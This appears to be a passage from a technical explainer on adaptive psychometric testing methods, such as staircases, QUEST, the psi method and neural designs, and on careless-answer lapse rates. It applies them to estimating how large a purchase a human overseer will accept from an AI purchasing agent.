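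Getting from the starting sum to the target takes additional judgments. If the experimenter starts at $10 and doubles the sum at each step, the overseer has to accept 28 purchases before the sum reaches $40. Kaernbach notes that experimenters usually modify the rules for the initial phase. Here they could use the simple staircase until the first refusal and then switch.

With a weighted rule, each step down has to be 19 times the step up, because acceptances are 19 times as common as refusals at the target. If an acceptance raises the sum by 5%, a refusal has to cancel 19 such raises, which means dividing the sum by about 2.5. The sum takes 34 acceptances to climb from $10 to $52, the true 5% threshold. Near the target, a refusal comes about once in 20 judgments and produces two reversals, one when the sum falls and one when it starts to rise again, so eight reversals take about 80 judgments.

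The 1991 paper's equation for this rule has the two steps swapped, an error Kaernbach pointed out in the 2009 post. A staircase programmed from that equation and meant for the 5% threshold would instead settle around the 95% threshold, which is $776 for this overseer.

### Why the fitted curve comes out too steep

Fitting a curve to an ordinary staircase run and reading off the 5% point would avoid these extra judgments. But that estimate depends on the curve's slope, and choosing each case based on earlier answers biases the fitted slope upward.

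This happens because some answers lead to a retest sooner than others. If the overseer refuses a $320 purchase, the next one is $160, and the run may stay below $320 for some time. If the overseer accepts it, the next purchase is $640, which they will almost certainly refuse, and the run returns to $320. The staircase therefore tends to correct an observed refusal rate at $320 that starts too low, but may not correct one that starts too high. In an extreme version, the experimenter asks about $320 a second time only after an acceptance. The observed refusal rate would then average 83%, though the true rate is 74%.

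Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022), in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs*, derive the size of the error:

bias of the observed rate = −Cov(T, observed rate) / E(T)

T is the number of times the experimenter presents a given sum. Above the threshold, a high observed refusal rate goes with fewer presentations, so the covariance is negative and the observed rate is too high on average. Below the threshold, the covariance is positive and the observed rate is too low on average. Together, these biases make the fitted curve too steep.

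In the worked run, the overseer refused none of the three $80 purchases and all four $320 purchases. The true refusal rates are 12% and 74%. The maximum-likelihood fit to all 20 answers is a vertical step at $160, the only sum with mixed answers. Chance could easily produce a fit this steep in such a short run, but the retesting pattern also tends to make the fit steeper.

Kristensen and colleagues simulated staircases and fixed designs with 25 to 100 trials per participant. The staircases gave worse slope estimates, especially in small samples, but the slope bias shrank with more trials and participants. They estimated the 50% point as well as the fixed designs or slightly better, because the errors on the two sides largely offset each other at that point.

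Overestimating the curve's steepness makes the cautious limit too permissive. If the experimenter estimates β as 6 when it is really 5, the calculated 5% limit is $65 instead of $52, and the overseer would refuse about 8% of $65 purchases.

A safer way to estimate the slope is to interleave two staircases with different targets and use the distance between their estimates. For the logistic curve, the 29.3% and 70.7% points are 1.76/β log10 units apart. Levitt tested this approach with five listeners, who judged whether a recorded voice came from the left or the right. He also tried targets of 15.9% and 84.1%. This wider pair took an average of 76 trials per test instead of 60, but its estimates of the curve's spread had about 30% less error variance for the same number of trials.

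### When a staircase is the sensible choice

A staircase suits an experimenter who wants the 50% point and knows little about the curve. The experimenter must assume only that refusals become more likely as the sum rises, at least over the range tested. Further assumptions can help in choosing the starting level and the steps. According to Levitt, if these are wrong, the staircase is less efficient but its result is still valid. Brown attributes the popularity of staircases mainly to their simplicity, and rates methods that use all earlier answers, such as QUEST, as more efficient.

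The simplicity also makes a staircase easy to audit. Each amount tested follows from the earlier answers by a rule that fits in a sentence or two, so a reviewer can check the log line by line without statistical software. The reviewer doesn't have to accept someone's initial guess about the shape of the curve either. This could matter to a company that has to justify an agent's spending limit to people outside the team that measured it.

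Oron warns that an experiment with a few dozen yes/no answers can easily fail, and that many statisticians express too much confidence in the designs they promote. One easy check is to run a second staircase from a different starting sum and see whether it ends near the first.

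## How do QUEST and the psi method choose the next case, and how well do they do?

QUEST and the psi method update a probability distribution by Bayes' rule after each judgment, so they use every answer so far to choose the next purchase. A staircase chooses the next purchase from the last answer or the last few, and earlier answers affect that choice only through the level the staircase has reached.

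### QUEST

Watson and Pelli published QUEST in 1983. The procedure, as Psychtoolbox's *QuestDemo* describes it in the documentation of a software package for vision experiments, has four steps:

1. State a guess at the threshold and a standard deviation for the guess. This is the prior.
2. Test at the peak of the distribution.
3. Multiply the probability of each possible threshold α by the chance that an overseer with that threshold would have given the answer. That is F(x; α, β) after "unacceptable" and 1 − F(x; α, β) after "acceptable". Then rescale everything to add up to 1.
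4. Return to step 2. A run typically takes 40 trials.

Suppose the experimenter guesses that the overseer's threshold for the purchasing agent is $100, with a standard deviation of 0.5 log10 units, so that the threshold has about a two-thirds chance of lying between $32 and $316. With β set to 5, the first case is $100. If the overseer accepts it, the distribution's peak moves to $184, which becomes the next case. If the overseer refuses that, the next case is $125. The steps shrink as the distribution narrows, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a step size.

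The bell shape of the prior matters because, with a flat prior from $1 to $10,000, a single refusal of $100 would move the next case to $1, since a refusal is most likely if the threshold is at its lowest. King-Smith and colleagues (1994) developed a version called ZEST, which tests at the mean of the distribution instead of the peak, so its next case would be roughly $11.

According to Psychtoolbox, the experimenter can test a different value from the one the software recommends, as long as they then enter the value they actually tested. This suits purchases well, since a realistic case might cost $179 or $189 but rarely exactly $184.

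QUEST's main weakness is that the user has to supply the slope. Vision researchers have a fair idea of its value. For detecting contrast in two-choice tasks, Psychtoolbox reports a steepness parameter of roughly 3 over a wide range of conditions. No comparable figure exists for overseers. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, a study of depth perception, explains that researchers often fix the slope because estimating it takes many more trials, and warns that a wrong value can bias the threshold estimate.

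Assuming too steep a slope also makes the result look more certain than it is. If β is set to 5 but is really 2, the 95% interval from 25 ideal judgments will be reported as $139 to $287 when it should be $81 to $493. The method suggested in Psychtoolbox for measuring the slope is to find the threshold first and then run many trials, for example 100, at each of several levels, but few overseers would sit through that many.

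### The psi method on a small grid

Kontsevich and Tyler published the psi method in 1999. It treats the slope as unknown and keeps a probability for every pair of threshold and slope on a grid. Entropy measures how uncertain the grid still is:

H = −Σ p log2 p

The sum runs over all the pairs. H is zero when one pair has all the probability and largest when every pair is equally likely. For each sum x that the experimenter could ask about next, the software calculates

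expected H(x) = P(refuse x) × H(after a refusal) + P(accept x) × H(after an acceptance)

and chooses the x with the lowest value.

A real grid has hundreds of pairs, but six are enough to work through by hand. Let the threshold be $50, $200 or $800, let β be 5 or 2, and give each pair a probability of 1/6. The entropy is then log2(6), or 2.58 bits. Suppose the overseer judges a $200 purchase and refuses it:

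| Threshold | β | Chance of refusing $200 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 5 | 95% | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| $50 | 2 | 77% | 16.7% | 25.6% |
| $200 | 5 | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| $200 | 2 | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| $800 | 5 | 5% | 16.7% | 1.6% |
| $800 | 2 | 23% | 16.7% | 7.7% |

For the top row, 1/6 × 0.953 is 0.159. Dividing that by 0.5, the average chance of a refusal over the six pairs, gives 0.318. The entropy falls to 2.27 bits. An acceptance would have produced the mirror image of this table with the same entropy, so the expected entropy for $200 is also 2.27. The same calculation gives 2.30 for $100 or $400 and 2.39 for $50 or $800, so the psi method would have started with $200.

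For the second case, the psi method shows the overseer a $100 purchase because it has the lowest expected entropy, 2.045 bits, compared with 2.055 at $200 and 2.126 at $50. The original QUEST tests at the most probable threshold, so it would ask about $50, which is less informative. The ZEST rule tests at the mean of the distribution, about $103, so it comes very close to the psi method's choice with much less computation.

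If the overseer accepts the $100 purchase, the probability of a $200 threshold rises to 51%. The slope remains almost as uncertain as before, with a 56% probability that β = 2 and a 44% probability that β = 5. In real experiments, too, the slope takes many more trials to estimate than the threshold. *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain*, which introduces a method that also minimizes expected entropy, reports comparably accurate estimates after about 30 trials for the threshold and 500 for the slope.

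### Two extensions

The psi method uses some of its cases to estimate the slope, even when no one needs to know it. Prins modified the method in 2013 so that the experimenter can decide which parameters matter. In this psi-marginal method, each of the curve's four parameters can be of primary interest, a nuisance or fixed, as Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* explains. The software still allows for uncertainty about a nuisance parameter, but it adds up the probabilities over all that parameter's values before calculating the entropy, so information about that parameter alone doesn't count in choosing the next case.

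The change makes little difference early in a run. In the small grid, the second case is expected to yield 0.22 bits of information, of which 0.20 concern the threshold. The change should matter more once the threshold is nearly settled and the psi method starts choosing cases to measure the slope. A company can treat β as a nuisance parameter if it wants the 50% point, but not if it wants the cautious 5% limit, which depends on β.

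Despite its name, QUEST+ (Watson, 2017) chooses cases by expected entropy, like the psi method rather than QUEST. It allows more than two answers, so an overseer could choose among "acceptable", "ask me first" and "unacceptable". Watson also lists category ratings and comparisons of pairs among its uses. The number of grid points multiplies with every added dimension, and *Bayesian adaptive estimation of high-dimensional psychometric functions* says that QUEST+ does not scale well beyond four dimensions.

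### Tests on simulated observers

The most direct comparison of these methods is recent. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated observers who judge which of two objects is closer, using only the slight difference between the two eyes' views. The researchers compared six ways of choosing the cases:

- constant stimuli at nine fixed levels
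- ZEST with a fixed slope
- the psi method
- psi-marginal
- psi-grid, a psi method that rescales its grid around the current estimate as the answers come in
- psi-marg-grid, a new combination of the last two

Each simulated run had 60, 90 or 120 trials, and the researchers repeated it 2,000 times for each of 13 true thresholds. The five Bayesian methods started from flat priors and from the same 12 fixed cases, which went from easy to hard.

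When the observers' accuracy rose steadily with the size of the difference, all five Bayesian methods had a median bias below 1% of the true threshold, against more than 3.5% for constant stimuli. With 120 trials, the middle half of the estimates from psi-marginal and psi-marg-grid spanned about 15% of the threshold, making them 3.6 times as precise as constant stimuli and 1.6 times as precise as the psi method. With only 60 trials, they roughly matched what the psi method achieved with 120, so not trying to pin down the slope saved about half the judgments.

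The 3.6 figure probably overstates the advantage over a well-planned set of constant stimuli. Chopin and colleagues spread the nine levels over a 3,000-fold range because they wanted one test for both sharp and very poor depth vision, and they note that a typical experiment would concentrate the levels around the likely threshold. A company that knows nothing about its overseer would also need to spread its cases widely, but one that already knows the limit is between $50 and $1,000 could concentrate them in that range.

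Some observers get worse again when the difference between the two views becomes too large, so their curve rises and then falls. All six methods failed on these observers when the software assumed a rising curve. The median bias was above 4,000%, enough to turn a $200 threshold into more than $8,000, and extra trials hardly helped. This is probably because wrong answers to the largest differences look just like the answers of someone with a very high threshold.

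Chopin and colleagues then gave the software an extra parameter to model the fall in the curve. The bias dropped below 5% for every method, and the spread for psi-marg-grid was 26.3% of the threshold with 60 trials and 15.5% with 120. For the two best methods, the extra parameter did not make the estimates worse at 120 trials even when the true curve kept rising, so the researchers recommend including it by default.

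An overseer's curve could bend in a similar way at the other end, as with the suspicious $3 charge for an industrial pump. Modeling that dip would require its own parameter. It is simpler to test only the range where the curve rises, as Chopin and colleagues also advise for software that assumes a rising curve. For purchases, that might mean starting at $20.

The researchers also simulated observers who answered at random, and counted how often a method nevertheless reported a measurable threshold. With software that assumed a rising curve, this happened in no more than about 1% of runs. With the extra parameter the methods diverged:

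| Method | Random observers given a measurable threshold |
|---|---|
| Constant stimuli | 56% to 63% |
| Psi and psi-grid | 21% to 34% |
| ZEST, psi-marginal and psi-marg-grid | about 4% at 60 trials, 0.15% at 120 |

These rates don't apply to acceptability judgments. The simulated tasks have right answers, and a guesser gets half of them right, as the curve predicts for differences too small to see. Random answers therefore produce a very high threshold estimate, which software can flag. But an overseer who flips a coin refuses half of all purchases at every price from $1 to $10,000. Because this curve is flat at 50%, a method that looks for a 50% point may well return an ordinary-looking sum in the middle of the range. A slope close to zero would reveal the random answers, so the slope is worth estimating at least roughly even when only the threshold matters.

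### Tests on people

Unlike simulated observers, who follow the formula the software assumes, people get tired or bored. Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye (2022), in *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations in visual discrimination tasks*, tested the same people with QUEST+, the method of constant stimuli and three interleaved staircases. Participants judged whether a disk was smaller or larger than a reference disk, whether a striped patch tilted left or right of a reference, or which of two patches appeared first.

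These tasks had right answers, but they are still closer to acceptability judgments than the simulated tasks are. Each had two possible answers, and the researchers looked for the point where a person gives each answer half the time, which reflects the person's bias.

QUEST+ used 64 trials in every task, from a flat prior. The other methods used more:

| | Disk size | Tilt | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
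| People in the analysis | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Trials, constant stimuli | 184 | 184 | 180 |
| Trials, staircases (average) | 76 | 108 | 115 |
| Correlation of 50% points, QUEST+ and constant stimuli | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of 50% points, QUEST+ and staircases | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Correlation of 50% points, constant stimuli and staircases | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The average 50% point did not differ significantly between methods in any task. For disk size, two methods' estimates of the same person's 50% point were usually within about 0.1 degrees of visual angle of each other, or 6% of the reference disk's diameter. Running a third as many trials therefore gave much the same estimate.

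Agreement was much weaker for order. The correlations of 0.25 and 0.42 were not statistically significant, and even constant stimuli and staircases, with far more trials, reached only 0.46. The task was harder, and most people's 50% points lay close to simultaneity, so there were few real differences to detect. Overseers may differ more, as the two managers with limits of $50 and $800 did, which would make them easier to tell apart. All these correlations are rough because each task had only about 20 people.

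The slopes are a bigger concern, because QUEST+ made people look more consistent than constant stimuli did in all three tasks. For disk size, the smallest reliably noticeable difference, which shrinks as the slope grows, averaged 0.075 degrees with QUEST+ and 0.096 with constant stimuli. The gap was larger for tilt and order. If the estimates from constant stimuli were right, QUEST+ overestimated the typical slope by about 28% for size, 39% for tilt and 60% for order. For an overseer with β = 5, errors of this size would raise the calculated 5% limit from $52 to between $69 and $86, where the overseer would actually refuse 9% to 14% of purchases. Paire and colleagues suggest using more trials or a well-chosen prior, and point out that Kontsevich and Tyler needed about 300 trials for a reliable slope.

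The researchers analyzed data from 69 people, after excluding 19 others. At least six of those excluded answered so inconsistently that the estimated spread of their curve reached the largest value the software allowed. Checking for estimates at that limit would also catch the overseer who answers by flipping a coin.

### Letting a neural network choose the questions

The psi method recalculates its grid after every answer and looks only one case ahead. In *ALINE*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network to choose the cases. They trained it on simulated experiments with known parameters, rewarding each choice by how much the answer raised the probability the network assigned to the true values. Once trained, the network produces both the next case and the current estimate in a single pass.

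In simulated runs of 30 yes/no questions, ALINE, which plans over the whole run, estimated the threshold and slope about as well as QUEST+ and psi-marginal did. Planning that far ahead brought no clear gain in accuracy on this problem. Chopin and colleagues limited the psi method to planning one step ahead because earlier work had found that planning two steps ahead was no better.

The experimenter can tell ALINE which parameters to target. When Huang and colleagues had it target the two error rates instead of the threshold and slope, it chose very easy cases, where a wrong answer is unlikely to be an honest misjudgment. It estimated the error rates about as well as psi-marginal did. QUEST+, which targeted all the parameters at once, did worse.

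ALINE is also faster, proposing a question in 0.002 seconds, compared with 0.02 for psi-marginal and 0.07 for QUEST+. An overseer who needs several seconds to read about a purchase would not notice the difference. Speed would matter for cases that vary in many ways at once, where grids become unmanageable. However, changing the prior means retraining ALINE's network, and Huang and colleagues warn that it can do worse on answers unlike those in its training.

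*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* removes the first of these restrictions. Its system, IMBUE, builds on ALINE and accepts outside knowledge when it is used, either as a histogram of likely parameter values or as earlier participants' answers. A filter compares each piece of knowledge with the current participant's answers and discards any that doesn't fit them.

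In its test on yes/no questions, IMBUE had the answers of five earlier simulated participants. When those participants resembled the current one, IMBUE had a smaller error than QUEST+, psi-marginal and ALINE from the second question on, but the gap narrowed toward the thirtieth. When they were unrelated to the current one, IMBUE did about as well as the methods without outside knowledge.

A second test, on preferences between baskets of goods, puts numbers on the gains and losses. The score is an estimate of the information gained after ten questions:

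| | No earlier respondents | Five similar ones | Five unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALINE, with their answers simply added to the data | 13.37 | 13.07 | 10.16 |
| IMBUE | 13.46 | 13.93 | 13.14 |

Good information raised IMBUE's final score by about 3%. Mixing unrelated answers into the data without a filter or suitable training lowered ALINE's score by nearly a quarter, and even similar answers did not improve it. The similar participants in these tests were also close matches, with thresholds that typically differed from the current participant's by about a tenth of the possible range. On the scale from $1 to $10,000, that would be a factor of 2.5, whereas the managers' limits of $50 and $800 differ by a factor of 16.

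### What a prior saves, and what a wrong one costs

A company could also get a prior from sources other than earlier overseers, for example by having a language model read the spending policy and the overseer's past emails and guess the limit. IMBUE can't take such text directly, and its developers leave descriptions in ordinary language to future work, but the company can turn the guess into a histogram or into the mean and standard deviation that QUEST takes as input.

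How many judgments the guess saves depends on how much confidence in it is justified. Each judgment made exactly at the threshold carries β²/4 of information about it, so a bell-shaped prior with standard deviation s carries as much information as 4/(β²s²) such judgments. The table applies this to a guess of $200 with β = 5. Its last column gives the sum that QUEST would test next if the overseer refused the first five purchases.

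| Standard deviation, log10 units | Range with two-thirds of the probability | Worth in ideal judgments | Next case after five refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $63 to $632 | 0.6 | $26 |
| 0.2 | $126 to $317 | 4 | $98 |
| 0.1 | $159 to $252 | 16 | $157 |

A vague guess replaces less than one judgment, although it still spares the overseer some pointless questions about $1 and $10,000. A guess that is usually right to within 60% replaces four judgments. A guess must be very precise to replace 16, and if a model could predict individual overseers that well, there would be little left to measure. This fits the IMBUE results, in which outside knowledge helped most in the first few questions.

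An unusually strict overseer might have a threshold of $20. With the middle prior in the table, QUEST starts at $200 and moves down slowly, because it treats each refusal as partly due to chance. This overseer would refuse all of the first ten purchases about 73% of the time, and the eleventh case would then still be $62. Even after 25 judgments made exactly at $20, the threshold estimate would be about $28. With a confident prior, finding the boundary therefore takes the most judgments for the people the prior describes worst.

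Paire and colleagues used flat priors to avoid introducing bias, though they cite an earlier study of children suggesting that QUEST+ can recover at least partly from a wrong prior. Chopin and colleagues mention a test of contrast vision that uses a strong prior based on many earlier measurements. They consider this appropriate if everyone's curve has the same general shape, but nobody has collected such measurements for overseers.

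IMBUE's filter only partly protects against a bad prior, because it needs answers to compare the prior with and is least reliable in the first few rounds, when the prior has the most influence. In a test of locating hidden signal sources, the filter made little difference to how the system handled a wrong histogram. Most of the protection came from training on a mixture of good and bad priors.

An experimenter using QUEST can take a simpler precaution and spread about a tenth of the prior's probability evenly over the whole scale, so that a few surprising answers can outweigh the initial guess. The experimenter can also watch for long runs of identical answers, which are a warning because cases near the threshold should get a mix of refusals and acceptances.

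The experimenter can also use the prior to choose the cases and then leave it out of the final estimate. According to Psychtoolbox, the original QUEST did this, but later experience favored keeping the prior in. Keeping it makes sense for vision, where researchers know roughly what to expect. When the prior is a language model's guess about one particular manager, it is probably better to calculate the estimate with and without the prior, and to ask more questions if the two results disagree.

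## What do careless answers do to the estimate?

A lapse is an answer that does not depend on the case, for example because the overseer's mind wandered or they pressed the wrong key. The calculations so far set both lapse rates, γ and λ, to zero, which treats every answer as a considered judgment. One careless answer about an extreme sum can then outweigh dozens of careful ones.

Suppose the purchasing agent's overseer judges 20 purchases at each of five sums, and refuses 1 at $50, 4 at $100, 10 at $200, 16 at $400 and 19 at $800. The best-fitting logistic curve has a 50% threshold of $200, a slope β of 4.8 and a 5% threshold of $48. The experimenter then shows one $10,000 purchase, and the overseer accepts it by mistake. The fitted curve gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 3,300.

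With both lapse rates at zero, only a flatter curve can make the answer less improbable. The new best fit has a β of 3.7. This one answer out of 101 hardly moves the 50% threshold, from $200 to $208, but it lowers the 5% threshold, the cautious limit, by nearly a third, to $33.

If the experimenter instead assumes that the overseer carelessly accepts 2% of the purchases they would normally refuse, β comes out close to 5 and the 5% threshold at $49, so the stray answer barely changes the estimate.

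### Making room for lapses

Wichmann and Hill (2001) made this problem widely known in perception research. In their example, an observer tries to detect a visual signal in a task where guessing is right half the time. The observer answers the first 49 trials at the strongest signal correctly, then blinks on the fiftieth and guesses wrong. This one error lowers the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if λ is fixed at zero, but the slope is 1.062 if λ is free to vary.

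They then ran 672,000 simulations, with 120 to 960 trials each and lapse rates of up to 5%. When they fixed λ at zero, the estimated slope was up to 30% too shallow, and the estimated threshold was wrong by up to about 8% of the stimulus range. The bias was largest when some signals were so strong that the observer should almost never have missed them. More trials did not reduce it. The confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value, and with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% interval.

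Wichmann and Hill's remedy was to estimate λ along with the threshold and slope, but restrict it to between 0 and 6%. They regarded a higher rate as a sign that the observer needed encouragement or replacing. The estimates were then essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials. With 120 trials, the slope tended to be slightly too steep, and they considered 120 too few for some of their designs. Fixing λ at a small value such as 2% was less reliable, because it worked only if the true rate was within about one percentage point of the fixed value.

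Few overseers would answer 480 questions about purchases. They can also make careless mistakes in both directions, accepting a huge purchase or refusing a tiny one, so the model must allow for mistakes at both ends of the curve. Wichmann and Hill simulated only tasks with a known guessing rate, where allowing for them at the top was enough.

### The lapse rate needs its own cases

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and confirmed that ignoring lapses causes serious bias. But the remedy did not remove the bias, and both thresholds and slopes remained systematically wrong. *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins's later summary of this research, reports that the bias was especially large when an adaptive method had chosen the stimuli.

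Answers from the middle of the curve provide very little information about its ceiling. Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate* shows this with 3,000 simulated trials, 600 at each of five levels. Even at the highest level, the simulated observer was right only 85% of the time. Curves with lapse rates anywhere from 0 to 10% fit these data about equally well, because a steeper curve with a lower ceiling passes through nearly the same points as a shallower curve with a higher one. The 3,000 trials narrowed the range of plausible lapse rates only slightly.

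The solution is to include what the documentation calls free trials, which use levels so extreme that a wrong answer is almost certainly a lapse. For the purchasing agent, these would be sums such as $2 and $10,000. The psi-marginal method can add them automatically, but only when an extreme case is the best way to learn about the threshold or slope. An experimenter can also estimate a single lapse rate from all of a person's judgments. If the overseer judges file deletions as well as purchases, and is equally careless with both, one rate can be estimated from both sets of answers.

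Wichmann and Hill do not appear to have replied to Prins directly. The nearest thing to a reply is a method that Wichmann later developed with other researchers. *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) presents this method without citing the criticism. The method replaces the hard limit on λ with a prior that makes high lapse rates gradually less probable. This prior has as much influence as nine correct answers to obvious cases. The software then averages over all plausible lapse rates instead of picking one.

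Schütt and colleagues compared the new software with the old on real data from vision experiments. The results differed by more than 20% on 63 data sets. In 45 of these, the observer's lapse rate was well above the old software's limit of 5%, so the old software fitted curves that were too shallow. Nine others had shallow curves and no data at high stimulus levels. For these, the old software estimated a lapse rate of 5% and the new one 0%, which Schütt and colleagues attribute to the different priors.

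Those nine data sets support Prins's main point. Averaging over lapse rates keeps the software from relying on a single badly estimated value, but it can't supply missing information about how often the overseer slips. A company that wants to know this still has to ask about some purchases whose answers seem obvious.

### One early slip

Lapses also affect which cases an adaptive method chooses. In the earlier staircase run, where the steps shrink after the second reversal, the sum reached $160 on the third judgment. Suppose the overseer had carelessly refused the second purchase, at $40:

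| Judgment | Sum | Answer | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | acceptable | × 4 |
| 2 | $40 | unacceptable (careless) | ÷ 4, first reversal |
| 3 | $10 | acceptable | × 2, second reversal |
| 4 | $20 | acceptable | × 2 |
| 5 | $40 | acceptable | × 2 |
| 6 | $80 | acceptable | × 2 |
| 7 | $160 | | |

The slip caused both reversals that were supposed to mark the end of the search phase. The steps therefore shrank while the staircase was still far from the threshold, and it took four extra judgments to reach $160.

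The final estimate is safe in this case, because the experimenter discards the first two reversals. A second careless refusal at $40, on judgment 5, would do more damage. Two of the ten reversals in the average would then be at $40 and $20. If the other eight still averaged $184, the estimate would fall to about $127. A careless refusal near the threshold would matter much less, because refusals are common there anyway and the staircase soon returns.

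QUEST also recovers slowly from a careless answer. With the earlier prior, centered on $100, if the overseer accepts the first purchase, the second case is $184. If they carelessly refuse it, the second case is $54, and even if they accept every purchase after that, the next cases are $80, $105, $133 and $164. Allowing for a 3% rate of careless refusals would raise the second case only to $55, because a refusal of $100 is quite believable at that stage.

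Jones (2018), in *Sit still and pay attention*, points out that staircases often start with an easy stimulus and need a long series of correct answers to reach the threshold, so there are many chances for a lapse to interrupt the series. A common precaution is to restart the test after an error in the first three trials. For the purchasing agent, the experimenter could start with a very small purchase and ask about it again if the overseer refuses it. Jones warns that neither simple rules like this nor models with a lapse rate fully solve the problem.

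### A test with children

Children lapse more than adults, so testing them helps show how much lapses affect each method. In *Psychophysics with children*, Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018) tested 31 children aged 6 to 7, 39 children aged 7 to 9, and 19 adults. Participants judged which of two fields of moving dots moved faster. One field always moved at 1.5 degrees of visual angle per second. Each person did the task with QUEST, staircases and constant stimuli, in separate sessions.

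Each session also had 16 catch trials with obvious answers, in which the faster dots moved at 8 degrees per second. About half of the participants made no errors on them, and the youngest children made the most. Because a guess is right half the time in this task, one error in 16 corresponds to a lapse rate of about 12.5%.

The researchers calculated thresholds from the same answers in two ways. They took each adaptive method's usual estimate, which is the peak (mode) of the distribution for QUEST and the average of the reversals for a staircase, and they also fitted a complete psychometric function afterwards. For QUEST, the average threshold was 1.75 degrees per second above the reference speed using the peak and 0.93 using the fitted curve. For the staircases, the figures were 1.29 and 1.20, and the difference was not statistically significant.

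Real participants have no known threshold to compare these figures with, so Manning and colleagues also simulated an observer whose true threshold was 0.97. They ran each method 2,000 times at each of several lapse rates, from 0 to 40%. The table shows how far the usual estimate lay above the one from the fitted curve:

| | No lapses | 40% lapses |
|---|---|---|
| QUEST, peak of the distribution | 0.19 | 2.57 |
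| Staircase, average of reversals | 0.06 | 0.56 |

Lapses also biased the fitted curves, but much less. Raising the lapse rate from 0 to 25% increased their thresholds by 0.18 to 0.26, depending on the method. Fitting helped even when the researchers fixed its lapse rate at zero, perhaps because the slope could still vary. Follow-up simulations showed that, without lapses, most of QUEST's error came from the slope it assumed. Manning and colleagues recommend fitting a curve afterwards, as long as the lapse rate is below about 20%.

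An experimenter measuring an overseer can easily follow this advice, since it requires no extra judgments. But the study measured the speed difference at which people are right 70.7% of the time, which is near the middle of the curve. It therefore supports using a fitted curve to estimate the 50% threshold, but not a 5% limit. The steepness bias in adaptive data, described earlier, is a larger concern at that limit.

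The error may also differ in direction. In the speed task, lapses make people look less sensitive, which raises the estimated threshold. An overseer's careless refusals lower the estimated threshold, and careless acceptances raise it. If the two are equally common, their effects cancel at the 50% point.

### What lapses do to a cautious limit

They do not cancel at the 5% point. Suppose the overseer in the running example carelessly refuses 3% of the purchases they would otherwise accept, and never carelessly accepts one. The chance of a refusal is then 0.03 + 0.97F, where F is the curve without lapses. It equals 5% where F is 2.1%, and that happens at $34 instead of $52. The same calculation for other rates gives:

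| Careless refusals (γ) | Apparent 50% threshold | Apparent 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | $52 |
| 1% | $198 | $47 |
| 2% | $196 | $41 |
| 3% | $194 | $34 |
| 4% | $192 | $25 |
| 6% | $189 | none |

With 6% careless refusals, the overseer refuses at least 6% of purchases of any size, so there is no 5% threshold to find. The staircase that raises the sum only after 14 acceptances in a row would drift toward $1. Even there, the chance of 14 acceptances in a row would be only 42%, so the sum would move down more often than up. With 3% careless refusals, the same staircase would settle, but at about $32.

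If the company knows γ, it can subtract the careless refusals and recover the $52 limit. This takes more judgments, because a 5% refusal rate is harder to detect on top of a 3% background. Matching the precision of 25 ideal judgments at the 50% threshold would take about 213 judgments at $52, compared with 132 without lapses. At $200, the same 3% background would raise the number only from 25 to 27.

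Measuring γ also takes many judgments. An overseer who answers 16 obvious cases without an error could still have an error rate of up to 17%, at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 answers without an error, and ruling out one above 3% takes 99. Measuring a rate of 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 obvious cases. Estimating a 5% limit directly is therefore practical only with a very attentive overseer or a good way of catching slips as they happen.

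### A slip or a sincere exception?

In the dot task, anyone who picks the slower dots on a catch trial has made a mistake. An overseer who refuses a $10 order of printer paper may also have made a mistake, but they may have refused because the price looked suspiciously low or because the supplier once sent counterfeit goods. There is no correct answer that would show whether the refusal was a mistake.

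The usual models don't allow for such exceptions. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* (Bak and Pillow, 2018) describes one in which an observer either attends to the stimulus and answers according to the curve, or lapses and gives an answer unrelated to the stimulus. With 3% careless refusals in the running example, this kind of model gives a 95% probability that a refusal of a $10 purchase was careless, but only 15% for a $100 purchase. The first figure is so high because the model allows almost no other explanation for refusing such a small sum.

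If the 3% are sincere, subtracting them makes the limit too permissive. The company would set it at $52 and expect the overseer to object to 5% of purchases of that size, but the overseer would object to about 8%.

Jones explains that tests for infants handle lapses by relying on a trained operator, who watches whether the child is paying attention and ignores the trials when it isn't. The operator decides based on the child's behavior, without judging the answer. But an experimenter who discards an overseer's answers because they look odd would remove sincere exceptions along with careless ones.

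Repeating the question is probably the most useful check. Suppose an overseer carelessly refuses 3% of small purchases and sincerely objects to another 1%. A single refusal is then about three times as likely to be a slip as an objection. If the overseer refuses the same purchase again, an objection becomes about eleven times as likely as a slip, because two independent slips in a row are rare.

Repeating a case helps detect careless answers only if the second answer is independent of the first, so the repeat should come well after the original. If the wait is days long, a different answer could also mean the boundary has moved. Repeats are much less informative near the threshold, where even a careful overseer will often give different answers to the same case.

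Asking for a reason can reveal what the overseer objected to. If they say the supplier is unreliable, the experimenter can show the same purchase from another supplier and see whether the answer changes. However, people may invent a reason to defend a careless answer. If the experimenter only asks about odd answers, the overseer may take the question as a hint that the answer was wrong. Also asking about a few ordinary answers, chosen at random, would reduce this problem.

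Catch trials can be used to estimate how often an overseer slips, but not to identify which of the other answers were slips. They are also harder to design for values than for perception. Jones could use a difference between images that was far above anyone's threshold, but an experimenter who assumes that nobody could object to a $2 purchase is guessing at the overseer's values. A case that includes an instruction to press a particular button has a right answer whatever the overseer's values are, although it only checks whether they are reading. Catch trials also add to the number of judgments. Jones used about 55 alongside 225 ordinary trials, or about one in five of all trials.

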